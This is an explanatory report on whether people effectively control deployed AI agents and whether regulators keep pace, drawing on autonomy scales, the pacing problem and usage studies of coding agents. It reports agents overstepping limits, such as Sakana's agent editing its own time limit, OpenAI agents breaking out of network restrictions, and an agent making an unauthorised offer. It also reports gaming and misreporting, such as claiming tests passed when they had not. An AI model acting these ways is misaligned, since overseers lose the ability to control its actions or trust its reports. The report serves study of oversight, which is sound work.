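# Are deployed AI agents under effective human control, and can regulators keep pace?

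## What control of an AI agent means, and what keeping pace would mean

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a code terminal or a payment account. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent given a request such as "fix this bug" keeps working until it finishes, gets stuck or meets a limit. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Leon Staufer and colleagues compiled from public documents, describes 30 prominent agents: 12 chat applications with agentic tools, five browser agents and 13 systems for business workflows. Critics claim that people do not effectively control these products and that regulators cannot keep up with their deployment, but they seldom define what they mean by "control" or "keep up".

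### How an agent works

Agents usually combine a large language model with software that carries out the steps the model specifies. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer for the research institute Data & Society, calls this software an action layer. For example, a developer might tell an agent to find and repair the fault that makes an online shop's checkout reject valid discount codes. The model first produces a plan to reproduce the error, find the code responsible, change it and run the tests. It then outputs a tool request, in this case a command to run the checkout tests. The action layer executes the command and adds the result, an error message pointing to one file, to the text the model works from. The model next outputs a command to open that file, and this cycle repeats until the tests pass, the agent reaches a limit on time or spending, or somebody stops it.

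Nobody wrote that sequence down beforehand. The developer supplied a goal, and the agent chose each step based on the result of the last, which is why Passi and Singh describe users as delegating discretion as well as action. They call the difference between the request and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. The developer wants discount codes that work, but the agent could also make the remaining tests pass by deleting the failing one. Something similar happened in 2024, when the company Sakana AI tested an agent built to do scientific research on its own. The company set a time limit on the agent's experiments. When experiments ran over, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments run faster.

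### Deployed agents and agents under test

Sakana's agent was under test rather than deployed, which affects what the case can show. A deployed agent is used by customers or in a company's live operations. An agent under test runs in a laboratory, ideally in an isolated test environment, which is a computer system built so that nothing the agent does can affect anything outside it.

Much of the public argument does not distinguish deployed agents from agents in training or testing. In the best-known incident of 2026, agents at OpenAI got past network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. A UN expert body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, examined the case. Its *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* places the agents in OpenAI's "cybersecurity training and evaluations". Yet in the press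 release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio speaks of events "in a real system, not a laboratory". Both descriptions are defensible, because the agents broke into real computers but were not products that a customer was running.

An incident in training is good evidence of what a model can do and how well its developer isolates it, but much weaker evidence of how often deployed agents go wrong, because a customer's agent has different permissions and tasks and a different person watching it. Likewise, a clean record among last year's products would reveal little about a stronger model that only laboratory staff have used.

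### Effective control

People have effective control of an agent when they can direct it, limit what it does, notice when it goes wrong and stop it in time to prevent serious harm. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses the term "loss of control" for the opposite condition, in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own. The word "reliably" matters because a stop button that works in most runs may still fail when somebody needs it.

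The panel's definition has no verb for noticing. That is a real gap, because a person who does not know that an agent has gone wrong has no reason to stop it. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what AI systems can do, and that people cannot contain or control what they cannot see. Passi and Singh build detection into their account, which divides effective oversight into four components:

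- knowledge: a realistic understanding of what the agent can do, where its limits lie and how it tends to fail;
- observation: sight of the agent's intermediate steps, assumptions and tool use as well as its final output;
- control: the means to restrict tools and data, to require confirmation for some actions and to forbid others;
- intervention: pausing, redirecting, reversing or shutting down the agent before errors compound.

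A means of intervention, such as a pause button, is useless to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to intervene. Passi and Singh find that the companies building agents nevertheless favour intervention, and sometimes control, over knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to make than a usable account of an agent's work.

A person can also understand an agent, see what it is doing and have the means to control it, and still act too late. Suppose the developer at the online shop knows the agent well, including that it sometimes mistakes live data for test data. The developer has a window that shows every command as it runs, permission settings and a stop button. While repairing the discount codes, the agent issues a command to delete the table of current customer orders, which it has mistaken for old test data. The command appears in the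 window immediately and finishes in under a second. The developer reads it four seconds later and presses stop, but the orders are already gone. A rule that held every deletion until someone approved it could have prevented the loss, and a backup would have let the developer restore the orders, but a better stop button would not have helped.

Whether an AI agent was under control is a separate question from who is to blame if it was not. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the UN panel treats a company's failures of testing and oversight as a technical failure of the model. They argue that OpenAI's agents had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules, so a harmful shortcut was predictable. The panel puts more weight on misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of goals that conflict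 with what its developers or users intend. The dispute matters less for the definition of control than for the choice of remedy, because effective control includes the company's permissions and monitoring as well as the model's behaviour. A company that restricts its agents poorly does not effectively control them, whichever explanation is right.

### Where a person can act

A person can act on the loop before it starts, between steps, while it runs and after it ends.

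Limits set beforehand fix which folders an agent may open, which outside services it may reach, how much it may spend and which actions it may never take. They work however fast the agent acts, and nobody has to watch the run, but they require foresight. Passi and Singh describe a difficulty with the written guidance that accompanies such limits, where too little leads the agent to misread the goal and too much means the user has done most of the work the agent was supposed to take over.

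Action approval requires the agent to ask a person before each action, or before each action of a given kind. The loop halts until the person answers, so the deletion at the online shop would have waited. Reviewing every step takes time and attention, which removes much of the agent's practical value. Agent products commonly reduce this burden in two ways. An auto-approve setting lets the agent act without asking a person first. An automated action check is a program, usually another AI model, that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person.

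In live monitoring, a person watches the agent work and interrupts when something looks wrong. Passi and Singh count approvals as part of monitoring, but the agent pauses only for approvals, so a person monitoring it live has to react at the agent's speed.

Reviewing an agent's work afterwards cannot prevent the first harm, but it can catch a fault before the next run and reverse whatever is reversible. It depends on records that a person can read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, produced 90 messages totalling 7,230 words to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Checking only the answer is quicker but misses a great deal. In the Data & Society fieldwork, an agent presented one fruit fly's measurement as a group average, and the result was within the permitted error.

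### The five autonomy levels

A product's design partly determines which of these openings its user has. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they rate it from 1 to 5 by the role left to the user. To show that the rating does not depend on the underlying technology, they keep the agent's model, tools and computer the same at every level and ask it each time to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

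| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search terms, summarises reports on demand, completes lines of code | Plan and run the whole job, calling on the agent when useful |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and takes a share of the work, such as the reading | Edit the plan, divide the tasks, take over the agent's share at any time |
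| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks which literature to pursue | Pause the agent, comment, request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle, such as a login page, or an action that needs sign-off | Approve, refuse, supply passwords |
| 5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report without consulting anyone | Read the activity log, use an emergency off-switch |

Scales like this are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts the five levels and traces the general idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea machines by remote control. Driving automation also has its own levels. The same label can refer to different levels on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of competing definitions, lists Feng and colleagues'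 levels alongside a scale on which level 2 is "AI as a consultant" and level 3 is "AI as a collaborator". Feng and colleagues put these roles in the opposite order because their labels describe the user's role rather than the AI's.

A high level of autonomy does not necessarily mean high risk. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs unattended all day but can use only a calculator, so it is very autonomous but can do very little. A far more capable agent ranks low on the scale if it must consult its user before each action. Levels 4 and 5 also carry similar risks if a level 4 agent needs only a single click of approval to do what a level 5 agent does alone. Feng and colleagues worry that disengaged users will approve such requests without reading them. The levels describe how much involvement a product asks of its user, but whether that involvement gives the user effective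 control depends on the task, the agent's permissions and the user.

Deployed products cluster towards the top of the scale. The AI Agent Index rates browser agents at levels 4 to 5. It rates business agents at levels 1 to 2 while a customer is designing them and at levels 3 to 5 once they are running, so a company may be closely involved in building an agent and then only watch it run.

### The pacing problem

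The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the laws and agencies that govern it. The complaint is much older than the name. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) found metaphors of law losing a race with technology in writing on railways, in vitro fertilisation, computers and the internet. The name appears in the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem* (2011), edited by Marchant, Allenby and Joseph Herkert, which its publisher presented as the first book on the subject. The same claim is now commonly made about AI. In *AI explained*, a UN News article, Daniel Dickinson (2026) writes that AI is "moving faster than governments can keep up".

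Some legal scholars think the law is seldom far behind technology. Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, points out that people who say the law cannot keep up rarely define what that would mean, and that in most cases there is little catching up to do. Killing someone with a new device is still murder, and the latest model of car is still subject to the rules of the road. Courts also cannot decline a case because the facts are new. In 1955 judges had to decide whether a contract accepted by telex, a networked typewriter, fell under the rule for telephone calls or the different rule for letters, and they applied the telephone rule. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), by a legal scholar also named Dickinson, goes further and argues that statutes written for one technology turn out brittle and protect established firms, while the common law already provides general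 tools.

Bennett Moses accepts that new technology causes legal problems, and she sorts them into four kinds: an activity may need a law of its own, the application of an old rule may be unclear, an old rule may cover too much or too little, or the original reason for a rule may have disappeared. All four concern the content of the law, but a sound rule can still go unenforced. As she notes in her earlier article, digital copying made copyright infringement hard to police. A fair test of whether regulators keep pace with agents therefore has to cover enforcement as well as the law's content, and it consists of four questions whose answers can be checked against the record.

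Law already covers AI agents in the sense that if an agent wipes a shop's customer orders, the shop still owes its customers what they paid for. Responsibility further up the chain is less clear. The UN panel's brief, which Tucker and colleagues quote, raises difficulties about causation, what counts as reasonable care, and losses too large for one firm to cover. Tucker and colleagues reply that liability for corporate misbehaviour is already sufficient ground for action.

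To keep pace, a regulator has to learn of failures. After an agent's failure, a shop may restore a backup and tell nobody. The evidence to look for is whether there are duties to report failures and how many reports arrive. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI observes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

To act, the regulator needs staff who can read an agent's logs, authority to demand those logs from the shop and the agent's developer, and authority to order the agent stopped. We can check for these by counting the qualified staff and reading the statutes, but not by looking at when a law was passed.

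A regulator keeps pace if it acts before harm spreads. It doesn't have to match the speed of product releases, because a rule against deleting other people's records still applies when a new model comes out. For a dispute over one telex, a judgment some years later may be soon enough. Agents are a harder case because most of the products in the AI Agent Index run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, so one fault in a model could surface in many companies' operations at once. But acting early also has a drawback. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) connects the pacing problem with a difficulty named after David Collingridge: while a technology is new and easy to change, regulators know little about its harms, and by the time they know more, people depend on it and changing it is expensive.

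## Theoretical arguments that supervision will fail as agents multiply

A developer watching a single agent can already be too slow to stop a bad command. There are four arguments that supervision will get worse as companies run more agents: people have too little attention, they give up too much control, they lose the skill to judge the work, and firms that keep checking lose business to firms that don't. All four rest on premises that are true of only some workplaces.

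### Limited attention

Adding agents increases the number of actions to review, but not the hours a person can spend reviewing them. If safety requires a person to review every action, supervision must fail once there are enough agents.

Even a few agents can act faster than one person can review. Suppose a company runs ten agents that each take 60 actions an hour, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to judge an action. Each hour, the agents would take 600 actions, which would require five hours of review, so the company would need five people doing nothing else. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes this as a problem of span of control, the amount of activity one responsible person can oversee, and finds that oversight is strained even when one person oversees one agent.

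A company could review only the riskiest 5% of those 600 actions an hour. Reviewing these 30 would take 15 minutes, but safety would then depend on how well the company picks them out. If six of the 600 are dangerous and the selection catches five, one dangerous action an hour goes ahead unseen, however careful the reviewer is. Selection also produces false alarms. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions raises 10,000 false alarms per million. At 30 seconds each, those would take more than 83 hours to clear.

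People may not agree on which actions are risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label 125 coding actions, many of them chosen to be difficult. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one only 45. Turan then simulated a human reviewer who makes no mistakes at first but becomes less reliable after a set number of reviews. When that number was 25, the system was less safe with every action sent for review, which let 57% of the dangerous ones through, than with 64% sent, which let 42% through. No people took part, and the simulation's result follows from the fatigue that Turan assumed.

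The load on human reviewers also depends on more than the number of agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study, *READY or Not* (2026), in which two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. The reviewers' accuracy matters too. In the same study, lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases needing review by 23 percentage points.

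### Control without watching

The argument from attention assumes that a person must review every action, which is its weakest premise. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which argues that AI will spread and be governed much as earlier technologies were, calls this an extreme form of oversight. It predicts that the reviewer will approve actions without scrutiny or that a less safe competitor will win. It instead favors methods from cybersecurity and safety engineering. Least privilege gives an agent access only to what its task requires, reversible actions let people undo mistakes, and circuit breakers stop the agent when it crosses a threshold, such as a spending limit.

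These methods reduce the time needed to review the ten agents' work. Suppose each agent works on a copy of the company's software with some test data, can spend at most $50 a day, and needs approval only before finished work goes live. If each agent finishes one piece of work an hour and a reviewer needs four minutes to judge it, reviewing takes 40 minutes of staff time per hour instead of five hours. The agents can still make mistakes between approvals, but they make them in the copy rather than in the live software.

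This works because the company can throw the copy away. Nobody can take back an email to a customer or a leaked password, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency off-switches and rollbacks may fail when agents take consequential and irreversible actions. Permissions can also fail to prevent harm when a series of individually permitted actions bypasses a control. Narrow permissions therefore answer the argument from attention for much of software development, but not for an agent whose job is to pay suppliers or negotiate with customers.

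### The comparison with employees

Companies already control staff without seeing most of what they do. When one person (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent), the two may have different aims and different information. Economists call this the principal–agent problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Jensen and Meckling's 1976 account of the problem to AI. Delegation has three costs: monitoring, constraints that bind the agent in advance, and the residual loss from decisions the principal would not have made. A company that lets an AI agent do more without asking spends less on monitoring and accepts a larger residual loss. No employer eliminates that loss with human staff, so it would be odd to require it of AI agents.

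The comparison supports familiar measures such as spending limits, audits and a second signature on large payments, but it does not hold for speed, copying or liability.

A monthly audit works on a careless clerk because a clerk can do only limited damage in a month, but an agent may repeat the same error thousands of times in a morning.

Employees also differ, so a colleague often notices what one person overlooks. Copies of one model share its weaknesses and can all fail in the same way at the same time. Using AI to monitor AI does not necessarily help, because the monitoring agents face the same risks, as *Law at the Speed of AI* notes. However, a repair to the model can reach every copy at once.

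*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that holding only the humans behind an AI agent accountable will not be enough, and that the law will need to be able to hold the agent itself accountable. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point to corporations as a precedent, since courts can fine a corporation or break it up although it has no mind of its own. But a corporation has assets that a court can take, and an employee who harms somebody may be personally liable alongside the employer and risks losing a job and a reputation. Unless the law gives AI agents something similar to lose, penalties will have to deter the company that runs them.

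Agents also seem better at the work than at knowing the limits of their role. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as coworkers in a simulated organisation, they passed 92.8% of technical checks but only 69.7% of organisational ones. One agent rebuilt a schedule correctly but also made an offer it had no authority to make. A manager who checked only the quality of the schedule would have missed the offer. The best agent outscored human professionals on every dimension, but the humans were new to the company and worked against a clock running at eight times normal speed.

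### Giving up control

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risk to people rises with the control they hand over. Their scale follows decisions as they pass from people to the system:

| Type of system | What the AI model does | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces output that does not affect what the program does next | Everything |
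| Router | Chooses between paths that a developer wrote | How each function works |
| Tool call | Chooses a function and the inputs to it | Which functions the program carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Chooses which steps to take, when, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writes new code and runs it | Nothing |

People can prevent harm only through the decisions they still make, so each step down the table leaves them fewer ways to prevent it. To support this, Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research and product marketing and sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values. They found that more autonomy brought both benefits and risks for efficiency and assistance, but mainly increased risk for privacy, security and safety. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people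 found the error by comparing warning systems. They see no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, so they conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents and that semi-autonomous ones offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

This list of possible harms does not measure how often they happen. The scope of the conclusion is also unclear. The scale places any system that writes and runs new code at the top, which would include coding agents already on sale. In the text, "fully autonomous" covers only systems that do so "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a coding agent confined to a copy of the company's software. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses a third threshold, opposing AI that can develop its own objectives.

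Less human control does not always mean more risk, as with the unattended agent that Feng and colleagues describe, which has only a calculator. Keeping a person in control can even increase the danger. In Chai and Railton's example, a driverless car has to avoid a collision without waiting for anyone's approval. The officers in 1980, by contrast, had other warning systems and enough time to consult them. Giving up control reduces safety when a person would have had the time, information and skill to use it well.

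### Loss of skill and context

Supervisors may lose that skill because of the automation they supervise. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators stay skilled and aware of a system's state by doing the routine work. Automation takes that work away and leaves them the emergencies, for which they are now badly prepared. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated systems of the time relied on supervisors who had once done the work by hand, and who had skills that "later generations of operators cannot be expected to have" (quoted in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, 2026). Later research added complacency to the argument. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found that people pay less attention to the parts of their work that a machine handles, according to *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*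 (2026).

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents and argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users who face repeated requests for approval stop reading them closely, lose track of what the agent is doing, and over time forget how to do the task themselves. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour confident summaries over ones that help people find mistakes.

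One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. This difference makes supervision harder to learn, but not necessarily impossible.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites some of the closest evidence, a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that may become cancerous. After clinics introduced AI assistance, the detection rate in procedures done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' effort could explain part of the fall.

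Gan and Gan also show how an organisation could lose skill without anyone being careless. In their model, human skill is worth less while an automated checker works well, so an organisation with a better checker spends less on practice. In one illustration, the organisation with the best checker catches 99.3% of errors while it works, against 86.8% for the one with the weakest. When the checkers first fail, the first organisation catches only 21.5% and the second 75.0%. The gap narrows to six points within ten periods as people retrain, but the errors missed in the meantime may be the ones that matter. These figures come from a model with chosen parameters, and nobody has yet measured the whole chain, from better checkers to less practice to missed errors, in a real workplace.

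Some industries require practice to maintain skills. To keep active status, a licensed US nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, and an airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings within 90 days. The EU AI Act requires competent overseers for high-risk systems but, as Gan and Gan point out, does not specify how they stay competent once AI does the routine work. Automation could also reduce the supply of new supervisors. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that firms that automate entry-level work remove the jobs in which future experts would have learned to judge it, a problem the paper calls the "missing junior loop".

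### Competition

Checking agents costs money and slows them down. If customers cannot easily see how much a firm checks, and other people bear part of the loss when an agent fails, a firm that cuts its checks can charge less and take business from more careful rivals. The rivals then have to cut their own checks or shrink.

Catalini and colleagues turn this into a model in which a firm chooses the amount of checking, B, that minimises

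C(B) + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

Here C(B) is the cost of checking, L is the amount of work agents do, and s is the share of that work that people verify. This share rises with B. The term τ measures how well the agents' aims match the owner's, from 0 to 1, and ℓ is the cost to the firm of each unit of unverified, misdirected work.

Suppose agents do 1,000 units of work, τ is 0.95, and people verify 60% of the work. Then 50 units are misdirected, and 20 of those go unverified. Verifying 80% of the work would cut the 20 to 10. If the extra checking costs $30,000 and the firm pays $5,000 for each such unit, the checking saves it $50,000 and is worthwhile. If the firm pays only $1,000 per unit because customers absorb the rest, the checking would save it only $10,000, so it rationally skips the extra checks.

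The result depends on who pays for the harm. With ℓ close to zero, spending on checks falls to the minimum. With any positive ℓ, running more agents strengthens the incentive to check, because there is more harm to avoid. This is probably too optimistic, because in the model the same checking budget covers the same share of a larger workload. That is unlikely when people review individual actions, as in the example of ten agents that need five hours of reviewing.

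The Knight First Amendment Institute essay accepts that races to cut safety are common, citing steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation, but argues that they end once regulation makes firms bear the costs of their poor safety. It also argues that safety can help a company win. Waymo introduced driverless cars cautiously and pulled ahead of Cruise, a more aggressive rival, partly because Cruise lost its licence. That comparison involves very few companies, in an industry where a regulator could take a product off the road. It is weaker evidence about agents that companies can sell without a licence.

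Market prices might also restrain agents directly. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models agents that divert computing capacity from useful work to work that only looks successful, such as passing a test without solving the problem. As diversion spreads, firms hire less labour and wages fall, which makes the remaining useful work more profitable. An agent that gives some weight to profit then has less reason to divert more. This restraint weakens if diversion also raises the risk of an economy-wide loss, and is absent if the agent gives profit no weight. Pinter also finds that spending more on checks does not always make people better off, although moving some money from AI capacity to checking can.

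### What each argument predicts

If human attention limits supervision, people who supervise more agents will review a smaller share of actions, or spend less time on each, and will miss more errors. Serious harm should rise more slowly where agents have narrow permissions and their actions can be reversed. It would count against the argument if reviewers caught planted errors as well with twenty agents as with two.

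The case against ceding control implies that, among agents with the same model, tools and permissions, those that involve their users less will cause more serious harm. Comparing agents with different tools cannot test this, because broader access could explain any difference in harm.

If relying on agents weakens people's skills, they should find fewer faults unaided after a year than they did at the start, and regular practice without the agent should shrink the difference. If long-term users instead get better at judging when to step in, experience is making up for at least some of the lost skill.

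If competition pushes companies to weaken their checks on agents, they will loosen those checks after their rivals do, especially where customers or outsiders bear the losses, and tighten them when liability rises. It would be evidence against this argument if firms kept strict checks without losing customers in markets where they could pass the losses from failures to others.

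## How people supervise agents in daily use

Coding agents log the commands they run, the approvals users give and each time a user stops them, so their developers can count how often people step in. Several developers published such counts in 2026. The most detailed study of supervision, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Experienced users let the agent run without approval more often than new users did, but they also interrupted it more often. People may stop supervising an agent as they get used to it, or they may supervise it differently.

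### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used data from Claude Code, its own coding agent, and from the public programming interface that other companies use to build Claude into their products. It can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but it cannot reliably link tool requests from the public interface into sessions. It therefore took a random sample of 998,481 of those requests and analysed each one separately.

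Some of the figures come straight from the logs, such as how long the agent worked before it stopped. For others, Claude read the material and estimated how complex a task was and whether a person seemed to be involved, and it scored each action from 1 to 10 for risk and independence. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, so they checked Claude's judgements against internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none, so the figures for human involvement are upper limits.

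### Longer runs and fewer approvals

At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file, but users could turn on full auto-approve instead. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Anthropic takes this as a sign of growing trust, though it adds that some users may just be changing a default that never suited them.

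The two groups may also contain different kinds of people. The comparison covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study was published on 18 February 2026, so users with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start.

Anthropic measured how long an agent works in one turn, which runs from when it starts on a request until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the longest turns grew. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds (the 99.9th percentile) rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks better models were only part of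 the cause and users were also giving the agent more ambitious work.

Even ordinary turns can produce more than a person is likely to read. A later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), found that each prompt led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, found a similar pattern in a sample of 13 million sessions from June 2026 on GitHub Copilot, a rival product. Users made few requests, each of which started a long automatic loop. The sample works out to about 59 model calls per session.

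Newer figures suggest that many users avoid approval prompts altogether. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. About 62% of users had at some point turned the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly. By June, about half of active command-line users had written standing rules that let the agent run some of these commands without approval. Many of the rules allowed any program in a common language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. Anthropic has since made an automated action check the default on most of its subscription plans.

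OpenAI has seen the same habits among users of its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that users switch to full access, write overly broad rules or approve commands they do not fully understand. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions would have needed a person's approval, which would take six hours at 30 seconds each.

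Running several agents at once makes them harder to supervise, but few people outside the AI companies do much of it yet. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, examined Codex use in the week before 11 June 2026. Among users at OpenAI, 28.6% had five or more agents working at the same time at some point that week, while about two-thirds of outside users never had more than one. At the top 1% of OpenAI staff, each person's agents ran for a combined 71 hours in an average day. If limited attention causes supervision to fail, the failures should appear first among heavy users like these.

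### Interruptions, questions and corrections

In the February study, users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic also found that the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

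*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study, tested some of these findings on data from outside Anthropic, using almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to make their logs public. The longest Claude Code runs were similar in length to those Anthropic reported, with a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes. But the agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. Anthropic had found that the agent asked more often than users interrupted. The two studies cover different users and may count questions differently, so it is unclear how far people can rely on the agent to stop itself.

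Most corrections came after a turn had ended. Developers rejected the work, corrected it or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. In software this is often soon enough, because a developer can discard a bad change before anybody uses it.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions, more than a quarter of them from an earlier version of the Stanford collection, and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer pushed back. In 38% of these the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and in 23% it had misreported its own work, for example by claiming that tests had passed when they had not.

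In about 90% of episodes, the only harm to the developer was wasted effort and lost trust. Another 8% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Eleven episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleting work the developer had not yet saved to the project's history. These severity ratings are rough, because the AI model that assigned them agreed with human experts on only 64% of a test sample.

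The low figure for lasting damage also reflects the developers' work. Most logs ended without showing whether anyone had fixed the problem. In 91% of the cases where a fix was visible, the agent made it only after the developer objected, and in 3% it corrected itself unprompted. Tang and colleagues conclude that safety in these sessions depended on continuous review by developers, and they doubt that such review will be practical when agents work for longer in the background.

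### How risky the actions were

The sample from Anthropic's public programming interface is broader because it includes agents that other companies built. Anthropic found that 80% of tool requests came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is about 8,000 actions in a sample of just under a million.

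Most actions scored low for risk. The groups of similar actions with the highest average scores included retrieving patients' medical records (4.4) and putting bug fixes into live web applications (3.6). Hiding code inside normal-looking software to steal access keys scored highest, at 6.0, but Anthropic believes that many such requests were security tests. Anthropic could not tell real actions from simulated ones, or see whether a customer's staff reviewed the agent's work later. It also left out tasks that only a few customers performed, so an unusual and dangerous use could be missing from the results.

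People appeared to take part in 87% of requests on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. A complex task gives an agent more chances to go wrong and a person more steps to keep track of, though it is not necessarily dangerous.

### Why a 93% approval rate settles little

The rate at which people approve agents' requests is perhaps the most widely cited evidence that they have stopped paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the rate at 93%, and the company's August figure is 97%. Anthropic believes many users approve requests by reflex. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real" and argues that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will clearly not lead to safe behaviour.

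They may be right, but the approval rate alone cannot show it, because users could catch almost none of the harmful requests or all of them at the same rate. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which five are harmful. At a 93% approval rate, users refuse 70. If they refuse at random, they catch 5 × 0.07 = 0.35 harmful requests on average. If they choose well, they catch all five and refuse the other 65 for ordinary reasons, such as preferring a different approach. At a 97% approval rate, they refuse 30, which would catch an average of 0.15 harmful requests at random but could still include all five.

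A careful reviewer would also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were harmless. In OpenAI's snapshot, an automated action check refused only seven of the 720 requests it reviewed, about 1%, so a 3% refusal rate is not obviously too low.

Anthropic supports its view by noting that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. This shows that people don't approve everything. However, a developer may reject a plan because another design would be better, rather than because the plan is dangerous, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance. Approval rates also leave out sessions in which users have turned the prompts off, and those users may be the ones who were most tired of them.

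### Less supervision, or a different kind

Anthropic interprets its February results to mean that users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users check each action in advance, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, people do not need to approve every action as long as they can intervene when it matters.

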